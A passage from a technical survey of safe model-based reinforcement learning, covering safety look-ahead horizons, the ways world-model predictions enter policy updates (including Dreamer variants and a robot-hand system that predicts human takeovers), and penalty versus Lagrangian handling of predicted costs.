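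The remark is correct if some action has a risk of exactly $p$. The result can be recovered by assuming a gap, where every action's risk is either below $p$ or at least $q$, with $q$ well above $p$. With $p = 0.1$, $q = 0.5$, $H = 10$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $C$ must exceed about 1.56, roughly fifteen times the value for deterministic dynamics. Without a gap, one action might carry a risk of 9.9% and another a risk of 10.1%. Their expected penalties for harm would be nearly equal, so a small difference in reward could outweigh the difference in penalty.

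Nangue Tasse and colleagues derive a similar dependence differently, using undiscounted tasks that end in either a goal or a failure. Their smallest safe penalty is proportional to the *diameter* divided by the *controllability*. The diameter is the longest expected time to reach an end, and the controllability measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of ending safely. With rewards between 0 and 1, a diameter of 100 steps and a controllability of 1, the penalty is 100. If the controllability falls to 0.1, the penalty rises to 1,000. Their algorithm estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values the agent has learned so far.

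*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) restates the horizon assumption without requiring such a gap. It assumes that if the total risk after an action reaches a chosen limit, the risk within the first $H^*$ steps also reaches that limit. The system uses this assumption to check each proposed action and replace it if necessary, so it only compares a probability with a limit and never has to outweigh a reward. Besides the car, the paper gives the example of a submarine that fails to surface and runs out of oxygen within a known time.

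They suggest setting $H^*$ from knowledge of the environment or raising it until the agent is safe enough. But a longer horizon requires more data. In their guarantee for a model built from counts, the number of visits needed for each combination of state and action grows with the square of $H^*$, so going from 10 steps to 100 takes about a hundred times as many visits.

### Dangers that unfold slowly

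The case for a short horizon relies on physical examples in which harm follows quickly. Brorholt and colleagues tested what happens when harm takes longer to follow. Their system starts with the set of possible transitions and learns their probabilities from experience. Normally it allows an action only if some choice of later actions keeps the estimated risk over the next $h$ steps at or below 5%.

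In a task called "crossroads", the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives a higher reward but carries a risk of slipping. In "gravity", the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The researchers repeated each setting 100 times.

| Look-ahead $h$ | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
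|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In crossroads, a longer look-ahead made no difference until it reached somewhere between 75 and 100 steps, when the danger disappeared. A designer who tried only 6, 12 and 25 steps would have concluded that the horizon didn't matter. The same caution applies to the choice of 10 over 5 steps in SMBPO, because Thomas and colleagues did not measure $H^*$ for any of their robots.

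A penalty alone did not solve these tasks either. An agent trained with a strong penalty but no check on its actions still ended 40.1% of crossroads episodes and 99.2% of gravity episodes in an unsafe state. Brorholt and colleagues explain that frequent rewards outweighed the rarer bad outcomes. Their discount factor of 0.9 may have contributed, since it reduces a penalty 100 steps away to less than 1/37,000 of its size.

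In gravity, the longer horizon also removed most of the reward. Much of this loss came from uncertainty about the model. With the true probabilities, the same kind of check at 100 steps gave a reward of 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe episodes, compared with only 8.27 for the learned model at nearly the same risk.

Too long a horizon can make an agent less safe. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay on its feet for the next $H$ steps, and used it to correct the robot's actions. They trained on flat ground, then tested on flat and uneven ground with stronger pushes. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise between success and reward. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and tended to overestimate the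 risk in unfamiliar conditions, so it intervened more often, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate. The system has no learned world model, so this result concerns the difficulty of learning to predict falls further ahead, not how errors build up in a rollout.

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that an agent cannot foresee some harms just by looking further ahead. For example, a slightly assertive merge into traffic may cause no collision but set off a chain of braking further back. The paper proposes keeping a record of past failures, near misses and recoveries, along with what led to them, and using it to revise the model. It offers no experiment to support this argument, and in crossroads, looking more steps ahead was clearly enough. But the learned model in crossroads covered every state that mattered. If a car's model leaves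 out the traffic behind it, looking more steps ahead will not reveal the chain of braking.

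## How do predicted futures enter the policy update?

Most systems use the world model's predictions to change the policy during training. An algorithm computes a loss from the predicted states, rewards and costs, and each gradient step on that loss adjusts the critic, the policy or both. Some systems use single predicted steps, while others use sums of predicted rewards or the model's derivatives. An older design gives the predictions to the policy as an extra input.

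How predicted futures enter the policy update affects how quickly a warning changes the early actions that matter, and how much damage a wrong prediction does. An estimate's *bias* (its average error) and *variance* (its scatter from one sample to the next) help in comparing the options. Running more rollouts reduces the variance but not the bias.

### Imagined steps in the replay buffer

The simplest option is to treat imagined steps as if they were real. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, trace this practice to Dyna, an architecture that Sutton published in 1990. Dyna alternates between learning from real steps and learning from steps that a model generates. Modern versions keep the steps in a *replay buffer*, a store of experience from which the algorithm draws its training examples. An ordinary critic $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return after taking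 action $a$ in state $s$, then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,d,s')\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}}\cup\mathcal{D}_{\text{model}}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma(1-d)\,\bar Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $a'$ is the policy's action in the next state $s'$, and $\bar Q$ is a slowly changing copy of the critic. The policy's loss is $-Q(s,\pi_\theta(s))$, averaged over stored states, so training moves the policy towards actions with high $Q$ estimates. SMBPO works this way and uses a penalty as the critic's target for any step that ends in a harmful state.

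The model only supplies examples. No gradient passes through it, so any program that returns a next state and a reward would work. Each target uses one predicted step, which keeps the variance low. But the target also uses the critic's estimate for the next state, so information about a danger moves back only one step at a time. In the staircase example, the first updates lower the value of braking 1 metre from the edge, which allows later updates to lower the value of holding speed at 2.5 metres and then of accelerating at 4 metres. A danger 25 steps away needs a chain of at least 25 such updates, which take computing time but cause no accidents.

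Real steps in the buffer partly offset the model's errors, but only where real and imagined data overlap. With a squared loss, the critic learns the average of conflicting targets. Suppose the buffer holds one real step in which the robot fell, with a target of −20. It also holds ten imagined copies in which a faulty model predicts safe floor, each with a target of 10. The critic learns $(10 \times 10 - 20)/11 \approx 7.3$, so the real fall lowers its estimate only from 10 to 7.3.

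Some later systems mix real and imagined data only for the critic. In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues train the critic on imagined rollouts with a weight of 1 and on stored real sequences with a weight of 0.3, while the actor learns only from imagined rollouts. Dreamer 4 trains its policy in the model without mixing in real data. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since updated to cover Dreamer 4, attributes this to a more expressive model and to large, diverse training data. The more expressive model is slower to sample from.

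### Predicted rewards in the critic's target

To move a warning back faster, the critic's target can include several predicted rewards before it falls back on the critic's own estimate:

$$y_t = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,\hat r_{t+k} + \gamma^H\, v(\hat s_{t+H})$$

This is called *value expansion*. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), the paper on the first Dreamer, cites two 2018 methods, MVE and STEVE, that use a learned model this way to give the critic more accurate targets. The loss is still a squared difference between estimate and target, and the model supplies only the numbers in the sum.

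Value expansion reduces bias from the critic but adds bias from the model. An error in the critic's last estimate is multiplied by $\gamma^H$, but errors in all the predicted states and rewards enter the target. The variance also grows, because each step adds a random draw of an action and often of a next state. When the discount factor is close to 1, the critic's error barely shrinks. At DreamerV3's value of 0.997, 16 steps reduce it by less than 5%. The main gain is that the target includes events within the horizon that the critic has not learned about yet.

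The best $H$ is hard to know in advance. The Dreamer systems therefore average over all the possible lengths, using the *λ-return*. *R2-Dreamer* (2026), a variant of DreamerV3 that keeps its actor and critic unchanged, gives the recursion in this form, with $1-d_t$ written here for the chance that the episode continues:

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma(1-d_t)\Big[(1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\Big]$$

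The return for the last predicted state is the critic's estimate. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each return relies on later predictions, from using one predicted reward and then the critic's estimate at 0 to using every predicted reward up to the horizon at 1.

### How a cost in the third step reaches the first action

The staircase rollout illustrates the recursion. The robot accelerates, holds its speed and brakes, with predicted rewards of 1.5, 1.5 and 1.0. For the third step, the model also predicts a cost of 0.9 and a 10% chance that the episode continues. Suppose the engineer subtracts 20 from the reward for each unit of cost. (Constrained methods instead adjust this weight during training, through a Lagrange multiplier.) Suppose also that the critic has not yet learned about stairs and predicts 1 metre of progress per step forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its estimate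 for every state is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

The calculation starts at the end. With $\lambda = 0.95$, it gives

$$\begin{aligned}
R_3 &= 1.0 - 20 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 10 = -16.1\\
R_2 &= 1.5 + 0.9\,[\,0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times (-16.1)\,] \approx -11.816\\
R_1 &= 1.5 + 0.9\,[\,0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times (-11.816)\,] \approx -8.15
\end{aligned}$$

Each step back multiplies the penalty of 18 by $\gamma\lambda = 0.855$, so about 13.2 of it reaches the first action. The advantage of accelerating is therefore $-8.15 - 10 = -18.15$. The choice of $\lambda$ matters a great deal:

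| λ | Return from step 3 | Return from step 2 | Return from step 1 | Advantage of accelerating in step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −16.1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −16.1 | −1.2 | 5.4 | −4.6 |
| 0.95 | −16.1 | −11.8 | −8.2 | −18.2 |
| 1 | −16.1 | −13.0 | −10.2 | −20.2 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the first action, accelerating, looks slightly better than average even though the same rollout contains a fall, so a policy gradient would make it more likely.

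With $\lambda = 0.95$, the update instead makes accelerating less likely. The policy's initial probabilities were 60% for accelerating, 30% for holding speed and 10% for braking. If the policy computes them with a softmax function, one gradient step of size 0.1 on this rollout changes them to about 31%, 56% and 13%.

The same update also wrongly discourages braking in the third step. Braking has an advantage of $-16.1 - 10 = -26.1$, the worst of the three, although it was the best action still available. This error disappears only after the critic learns a lower value for that state. Once its estimate for the robot at 1 metre and 1.5 metres per second has fallen to, say, −17, braking there has an advantage of +0.9. Lower estimates alone can also reduce the returns of earlier actions. If the critic's value for the state after accelerating drops from 10 to −11.8, the first action's return is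 $1.5 + 0.9 \times (-11.8) \approx -9.1$ even with $\lambda = 0$.

Extra predicted steps have helped less in ordinary benchmarks than this example suggests. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that each additional step brings, at best, a smaller improvement in learning speed than the one before. Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics did not make learning significantly faster. Retrace, a model-free method that builds multi-step targets from stored experience, did about as well without the added computation of running a model.

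That study measured how quickly agents learned to earn reward, which is a different problem from avoiding a rare danger at a fixed delay. In the crossroads task of Brorholt and colleagues, a longer look-ahead made no difference until it was long enough to include the harm. Retrace is also limited because its targets include a fall only if the agent has actually fallen.

### Gradients through the model

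The first Dreamer used its λ-returns in another way. Every part of a rollout is a neural network, so calculus gives the effect of each action on each later reward. To make this possible, the policy computes its action as a fixed function of its parameters and a random number $\epsilon$:

$$a = \tanh\big(\mu_\theta(s) + \sigma_\theta(s)\,\epsilon\big)$$

The actor's loss is the negative λ-return, summed over the states of the rollout. For the first action and the third reward, its gradient contains the product

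$$\frac{\partial \hat r_3}{\partial s_3}\;\frac{\partial s_3}{\partial s_2}\;\frac{\partial s_2}{\partial a_1}\;\frac{\partial a_1}{\partial \theta}$$

A change in the policy's parameters alters the first action, which alters the second state, then the third state and finally the reward. The world model's weights stay fixed during this update. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that freezing the weights does not stop derivatives from passing through the imagined states and actions.

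If the delivery robot could choose any acceleration, adding 0.1 metres per second to its speed in the first step would carry it 0.3 metres further by the end of the third, because the extra speed lasts for three steps. The same change in the third step would add only 0.1 metres. A single rollout gives both figures without comparing many good and bad rollouts, so the variance is low when the model is smooth and the horizon is short. On 20 simulated control tasks with camera images, the first Dreamer averaged a score of 823 after 5 million steps, while D4PG, the best model-free agent in the comparison, averaged 786 after 100 million.

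The predicted cost contributes to the policy gradient only where its slope is nonzero. If a perfect cost predictor outputs 0 on the floor and 1 beyond the edge, its slope is zero everywhere except exactly at the edge, so the cost contributes nothing to the gradient, even in a rollout that ends in a fall. A slightly inaccurate predictor whose cost rises gradually near the edge does provide a gradient that pushes the policy away from it.

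*PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with a ball that sticks to a wall on contact, so the distance it travels jumps at certain launch angles. The paper compared gradient descent on the true function with gradient descent on two learned approximations, and measured how far each fell short of the best possible result.

| Function used for the gradient | Error of the approximation | Shortfall from the optimum |
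|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.0 | 16.85 |
| Ordinary network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| Network with stronger smoothing | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The least accurate approximation led to the best result by far.

Smoothness also affects the variance, which grows roughly as $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^{2H}$, where $\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ is the factor by which one step of the dynamics magnifies a small change. If this factor is 1.2, the variance grows about threefold over 3 steps and about 340-fold over 16. Georgiev and colleagues found that for a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, a learned model gave a better signal-to-noise ratio than the true equations. A model trained to predict 16 steps kept this ratio high over longer rollouts than one trained to predict 3.

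PWM first trains a world model on recorded data, then differentiates through it to train a separate policy for each task. The policy maximises the predicted rewards up to the horizon plus the critic's estimate for the last state. The tests covered five simulated bodies, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid with 152 controls, with ten random seeds each. PWM earned more reward overall than SHAC, a similar method that differentiates through the simulator itself, but it did not scale well to the humanoid.

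When the researchers made the hopper's contact with the ground stiffer and more realistic, SHAC's reward fell by 48%, while PWM's stayed about the same. In a test on 80 tasks, PWM earned up to 27% more reward than TD-MPC2, which plans with its model at every step. Training each policy took 9.3 minutes on one graphics processor. In another test, models with less smoothing predicted better, and policies trained in them improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower reward.

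None of these tasks had a cost signal. Near a staircase, a smooth model predicts some cost before the edge, which makes the robot cautious, but it underestimates the cost just beyond the edge, which makes a fall look milder than it is. Timor and colleagues likewise find that smoother models tighten their theoretical limit on the error in predicted return, but warn that smoothing may increase the model's prediction error.

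### Making good imagined actions more likely

Later Dreamers went back to the basic policy gradient, also called the likelihood-ratio gradient or Reinforce, and applied it to imagined rollouts. DreamerV3's actor minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[\operatorname{sg}\!\left(\frac{R^\lambda_t - v(s_t)}{\max(1,S)}\right)\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) + \eta\,\mathrm{H}[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)]\right]$$

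The operator $\operatorname{sg}$ stops gradients, so the fraction inside it acts as a fixed number that scores the action. No derivative passes through the dynamics, the reward predictor or the critic. The last term rewards randomness in the policy, with a weight $\eta$ of 0.0003.

The method therefore works with a hard-edged cost and with discrete actions such as key presses. In the staircase example with $\lambda = 0.95$, the rollout that ends in a fall has a return of −8.15, while holding speed and then braking twice has a return of 8.84. The gradient shifts probability from the first towards the second, although the cost has no slope in either. But each rollout provides only a score for the actions it contains, so the algorithm needs many rollouts to find out which action made the difference. This causes the method's high variance, which subtracting the critic's estimate reduces but does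 not eliminate.

The scale $S$ is a running average of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. Hafner and colleagues chose percentiles so that outliers would not shrink all the other returns. This also suits rare accidents. If most returns lie within 10 points of one another, $S$ is about 10, and a fall with an advantage of −100 enters the loss as −10. If they had divided by the full range, a single fall would have made the differences between ordinary actions very small.

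More rollouts help against some errors in the predicted reward but not others. Timor and colleagues prove that random errors with an average of zero leave the Reinforce gradient correct on average. They add at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2 H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

to its variance, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors, $K$ the number of rollouts and $W^2$ a measure of how sharply the policy's log-probabilities respond to its parameters. Ten times as many rollouts cut this term to a tenth. A systematic error generally stays in the gradient however many rollouts the algorithm runs. If a predictor always overlooks the stairs, a million rollouts simply repeat the mistake.

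These results assume that the states follow the true dynamics. A dynamics model would add its own errors, which may also take more data to reduce. In a synthetic environment, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much data cut the reward model's squared error by a factor of about 9, but the dynamics model's by a factor of only 1.3. Predicting one number is easier than predicting a whole state, but a cost that occurs once in a thousand steps may be much harder to learn than their reward was.

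Dreamer 4 changed the loss again. It uses only the sign of each advantage. The algorithm sorts the imagined states into a set $\mathcal{D}^+$ with positive or zero advantages and a set $\mathcal{D}^-$ with negative ones, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}})\big]$$

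Each of the first two terms averages over the states in one set, and the last averages over all the states. With $\alpha = 0.5$, both sets have equal weight. The last term, with $\beta = 0.3$, keeps the policy close to a frozen copy that imitates human players. Using signs makes tasks with different reward scales count equally, without a scale like $S$.

Dreamer 4's sign-based loss looks worse for safety than Reinforce. Suppose an action has an advantage of +1 in 99 of 100 rollouts and −1,000 in the remaining one. Its average advantage is about −9, so Reinforce makes the action less likely. If the batch has about as many positive advantages as negative ones, the sign-based loss gives each rollout about the same weight and makes the action more likely. A designer could avoid this with a separate cost critic or by training on average advantages. Dreamer 4's experiments had no cost signal, so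 they do not show how serious the problem is.

Dreamer 4 shows how far training inside a world model can take a policy. In 1,000 hour-long episodes of Minecraft, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on the vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained only to imitate human players made the pickaxe in 11%. To keep the world model's predictions from becoming optimistic, Hafner and colleagues did not train the dynamics on the half of the recordings they had selected because the player completed a task. This precaution also applies to safety.

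### Predicted futures as an input to the policy

All the methods so far use the model's predictions as evidence about how good an action is. *Look Before You Leap* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2018) instead gave the predictions to the policy, which learned how to use them. The agent moved through photographs of real buildings, following instructions such as "turn right and walk up the stairs". It had six actions: turn left or right, tilt the camera up or down, move forward and stop.

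Before each decision, a look-ahead module runs one two-step rollout for each of the five actions other than stopping. The environment model predicts a reward and a compressed description of the next view. A copy of the ordinary policy then picks a second action, and the environment model predicts again. A recurrent network encodes each rollout as a list of numbers. The action predictor receives all five lists, along with the usual camera and instruction information, and outputs a probability for each action.

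Wang and colleagues first trained the environment model on routes where the agent copied the human demonstration 95% of the time and otherwise moved at random. They then froze the model. The policy loss combines imitation with Reinforce, and the weight on imitation starts at 1 and falls towards 0.1. The reward comes from the environment rather than the model, and is the reduction in distance to the goal plus a bonus for success.

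| Agent | Success in familiar buildings | Success in new buildings (validation) | Success in new buildings (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 38.6% | 21.8% | 20.4% |
| Imitation only | 40.2% | 21.3% | 22.1% |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | 41.9% | 21.5% | 23.1% |
| With look-ahead | 42.9% | 24.6% | 25.3% |

Look-ahead raised the success rate over model-free learning by 1 percentage point in familiar buildings and by 2 to 3 points in new ones. These were useful gains in 2018, though the agent still failed three times out of four in new buildings.

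Prediction errors have a different effect here than in the other uses. A wrong prediction does not change the training returns, so it does not bias the gradient, and the policy can learn to ignore predictions that are useless. But for the same reason, the agent does not learn to avoid a danger from imagined accidents alone. It has to learn from real returns or demonstrations that a predicted future is bad. The predictions then help it recognise similar futures elsewhere. The agent must also run the model before every decision, in this case for ten steps.

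### A world model that predicts when a human would take over

*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) combines several of these ideas in WHIRL, a system for robot hands, and demonstrates them on a real robot. An arm with a 16-joint hand learns to grasp and move objects while a person watches. When the robot is about to fail, the person presses a foot pedal and steers the arm and hand. Earlier systems used such takeovers as examples to imitate or as a safety statistic, but WHIRL also trains its world model to predict them.

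The robot starts with a policy that imitates 15 to 30 demonstrations per task. That policy stays fixed, and reinforcement learning adds small corrections to its actions. The world model takes a compressed state $z_t$ and an action and predicts one step ahead. Five networks predict the next state, and other outputs predict the reward $\hat r$, the chance $\hat d$ that the episode ends, and the probability $\hat p$ that the person will be in control at the next step. The spread $u$ of the five predictions measures epistemic uncertainty.

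The critic learns mainly from real steps, with an ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}$. The model adds a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}} + 0.05\;\mathbb{E}\Big[g_u\big(Q(z_t,\tilde a_t) - y\big)^2\Big], \qquad y = \hat r + \gamma(1-\hat d)\min_k \bar Q_k(\hat z_{t+1},\tilde a_t)$$

Here $\tilde a_t$ is the action the current policy proposes, and the minimum over several critics guards against overestimates. The critics also take the imitation policy's action as an input, which the formula leaves out. The real data don't include the outcome of $\tilde a_t$ if the robot took a different action at the time, so the model predicts it. As printed, the target pairs the predicted next state with the current action, whereas the ordinary target pairs it with a new action chosen for that state. At 20 steps per second the two actions are often similar, but they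 may differ at the moment of contact, when timing matters most.

The gate $g_u = \sigma((0.03-u)/0.01)$ reduces the term when the five networks disagree, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $u$ is the networks' spread. The gate is about 0.88 at $u = 0.01$, 0.5 at $u = 0.03$ and 0.12 at $u = 0.05$.

The predicted takeover enters only the actor's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}}^{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} - 0.4\;\mathbb{E}\Big[g_u\big(\hat r - \hat d - 0.4\,\hat p - u\big)\Big]$$

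The gradient of this term passes through the model's outputs to the action, as in the first Dreamer, but over a single step. The term's weights make the takeover signal fairly mild. The predicted reward is 10 for success and −0.01 for any other step. The penalty for raising the predicted chance of a takeover from 10% to 90% therefore equals the gain from about 3 extra percentage points of predicted success in the next step.

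Yin and colleagues deliberately kept takeovers out of the critic's target. The label records one operator's choice, which depends on the operator's habits as well as on the danger, and the critic would spread the effect of those habits to the values of all earlier states. But without takeovers in its target, the critic can't pass the takeover warning back to earlier states either, so the warning covers only the next step. The labels partly compensate for this if the operator acts early. But the rule was to press the pedal when the robot was about to leave its permitted workspace, or when it had already dropped the object or visibly lost its grip. For grasping, many labels therefore mark failures that have already begun.

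The gate multiplies the whole actor term, so as a side effect it also scales down the penalties for takeovers and for uncertainty. At a spread of 0.1, the gate is below 0.001 and both penalties have almost no effect. The robot therefore depends on the critic and the person when the model's predictions are most uncertain.

The researchers tested the trained policies on five tasks with the pedal disabled. They compared WHIRL with three simpler systems: the imitation policy alone, corrections learned without a human, and corrections learned with takeovers but no world model.

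| Task | Imitation only | Learning without a human | Takeovers, no world model | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20/30 | 25/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick up a LEGO object | 19/30 | 24/30 | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Pick and place | 13/30 | 19/30 | 18/30 | 27/30 |
| Pull a drawer open | 11/20 | 14/20 | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Open drawer, place object, close drawer | 7/20 | 13/20 | 12/20 | 17/20 |

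Over all five tasks, WHIRL succeeded in 122 of 130 attempts, compared with 93 for the system with human takeovers but no world model. A system trained without any human succeeded in 95, so takeovers alone did not improve the final policy. WHIRL also needed less help during training. In the drawer task, humans controlled 1.8% of steps at the end of training, compared with 11.3% without the world model.

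To find out which part mattered, the researchers removed the takeover term from the actor's loss and kept the rest of the model. In the LEGO and drawer tasks, this version took longer than the full system to reach the point where it hardly needed help, and the version without any world model took longest. The predicted takeovers therefore reduced the need for human help. The researchers did not report success rates for the version without the takeover term, so the term's share of the gain in final success is unknown.

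The evidence has other limits. Each system had only one training run per task. The same operator oversaw all the runs, knew which system was running, and could have stepped in sooner for one than for another. The final success rates avoid that problem because nobody could correct the robot during those tests. Compared with the system that used takeovers but no world model, the one-sided p-values were 0.026, 0.026 and 0.008 for the three picking tasks and 0.091 and 0.078 for the drawer tasks. After a standard correction for five comparisons, only the p-value for pick and place stays below the usual threshold. All tests used familiar objects, moved by at most 15 centimetres.

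### How directly do model errors reach the policy?

| Use of the prediction | What the update takes from the model | Main effect of a model error | Variance | Rollouts needed when acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined steps in the buffer | Single steps, as examples | Wrong critic targets, partly corrected by real steps | Low | No |
| Value expansion and λ-return | Sums of predicted rewards | Errors from all steps enter the critic's targets | Grows with the horizon | No |
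| Gradients through the model | Derivatives of states, rewards and costs | Wrong slopes change the direction of the update | Low over short, smooth rollouts, but can grow exponentially | No |
| Likelihood of imagined actions | Scores for actions | Wrong scores favour wrong actions | High | No |
| Input to the policy | Encoded predictions | Misleading inputs, which the policy can learn to discount | Similar to model-free learning | Yes, at every step |

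Gradients through the model pass on its errors most directly, because they depend on the model's slopes as well as its predictions. A model can predict accurately and still have the wrong slopes. Suppose a model's predicted positions are never off by more than 1 centimetre, but the error follows a sine wave with a wavelength of 5 centimetres. The model's slope is then off by up to $2\pi/5 \approx 1.26$. If the true slope is 1, the gradient points the wrong way in some places. This helps to explain why a smoother but less accurate model worked better for PWM.

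Scoring imagined actions avoids errors in the model's gradients, but which actions are reinforced still depends on the model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, training moves the policy there, and the actor's loss includes no real steps to counteract this. In value expansion, model errors affect the critic before they reach the policy, so training the critic on real data can dilute them. DreamerV3 does this with an extra critic loss. A buffer that mixes real and imagined steps protects the critic used to train the policy in the same way. WHIRL differentiates through its model but limits the effect of model errors by looking only one step ahead, giving the model-based term less weight when its networks disagree, and learning mainly from real steps.

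Only Wang and colleagues' design has to run rollouts when the agent acts. DreamerV3 draws each action from its actor without looking ahead. It still has to run the world model's encoder and recurrent memory at every step, because the actor takes the model's internal state as input. If that state no longer includes a person behind a door, the policy acts as if nobody were there.

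## How are predicted dangers weighed against predicted reward?

In the staircase example, the engineer subtracted 20 from the reward for each unit of predicted cost. That weight largely determined whether the robot learned to slow down, but training data cannot show what it should be. Researchers either fix the weight in advance or set a limit on cost and let an algorithm find the weight, and both approaches first need a cost signal.

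### Where the cost signal comes from

The simplest source of danger predictions is a rule, such as SMBPO's function for recognising harmful states. When the input is a list of sensor readings instead of an image, SafeDreamer similarly calculates the cost from the observation that its model reconstructs.

Such a rule is hard to write for camera images, so the environment provides the cost and the model learns to predict it. In Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, the simulator assigns a cost when the robot enters a hazardous area or touches certain objects. Because costs are rare, Huang and colleagues also tried giving unsafe steps more weight in the cost predictor's loss, which seemed to help reduce the agent's cost.

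*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses a separate, frozen vision-language model as a judge to score images of the scene during training. Each score describes the state after an action, so it reflects a later danger only if the image already shows signs of one.

People can also supply the signal. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 600 recorded episodes of a car-racing game. A person drove inside the trained model for about five minutes, deliberately visiting unsafe states, then compared 500 pairs of short clips from these drives. For each pair, they marked whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which they preferred.

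A reward model was trained on the answers. If only one clip was safe, its label was 1, meaning it should win with certainty. If both were safe, the preferred clip's label was 0.75. The reward model turns the difference between two clips' total rewards into a probability of winning, so a label of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. A label of 1 would require an infinite difference, so safety influences the learned reward more than preference does, but danger has no separate cost or limit.

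With these justifications, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with preferences alone, but its return was significantly lower than in one of the two versions without justifications. Answering took about 8 seconds per pair with justifications and 7 without. The car still stayed off the grass when 60% of the answers about pairs of two safe clips were corrupted. It tolerated errors in up to about 10% of the answers about unsafe clips, but failed above 15%. The agent planned with the reward model and did not train an actor. The car had no accidents while learning from the person, although the original recordings included deliberate unsafe driving.

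### A fixed penalty or a limit on cost

Suppose the delivery robot can drive fast or carefully. Driving fast earns a reward of 10 per delivery and ends in a fall 30% of the time. Driving carefully earns 7 and ends in a fall 2% of the time. With a penalty of 10 per fall, fast driving scores $10 - 3 = 7$ and careful driving scores $7 - 0.2 = 6.8$, so the robot drives fast. At a penalty of 12 it drives carefully. If the engineer then doubles all the rewards but leaves the penalty at 12, the robot goes back to driving fast.

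A limit of 0.1 falls per delivery means the same thing whatever the scale of the reward. The best policy under this limit is to drive fast on two deliveries out of seven and carefully on the other five, which earns about 7.86 and produces exactly 0.1 falls per delivery. The agent earns more by using all the risk the limit allows, whereas a penalty always rewards a further reduction in risk.

The right penalty also depends on the delay before harm, as the bound for SMBPO showed. An algorithm can adjust the penalty weight so that it need not be calculated, but this does not always work better. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trains several agents together in a world model that predicts cost. On one continuous-control task, the agents met a tight cost limit when predicted cost advantages had the same weight as reward advantages, but not when a learned multiplier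 set the weight. The paper takes this as a sign that the model's cost estimates were not the bottleneck.

### Deriving the Lagrangian form

Let $\hat J_R(\pi)$ and $\hat J_C(\pi)$ be the expected reward and cost that the world model predicts for a policy. The agent should maximise $\hat J_R$ subject to $\hat J_C \le b$. The Lagrangian form combines the two:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda_p \ge 0}\;\Big[\hat J_R(\pi) - \lambda_p\big(\hat J_C(\pi) - b\big)\Big]$$

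Here $\lambda_p$ is the Lagrange multiplier, not the $\lambda$ of the λ-return. If a policy's predicted cost is below the limit, the bracket after $\lambda_p$ is negative, so the minimum is at $\lambda_p = 0$ and the policy's score is its predicted reward. If the cost is above the limit, a larger multiplier always lowers the score, so the minimum is minus infinity. The outer maximisation therefore never selects a policy that breaks the limit, as long as some policy meets it.

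A program can't train on a score that jumps to minus infinity, so it changes the policy and the multiplier in small steps. Each policy step follows $\nabla_\theta \hat J_R - \lambda_p \nabla_\theta \hat J_C$, with the multiplier $\lambda_p$ held fixed as a penalty. The multiplier rises while the predicted cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

In the delivery example, the multiplier settles near $3/0.28 \approx 10.7$, where fast and careful driving score the same. Fast driving scores higher just below that value and careful driving scores higher just above it, so the policy may swing between the two instead of settling on the mixture that the limit allows.

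### Two updates of the multiplier

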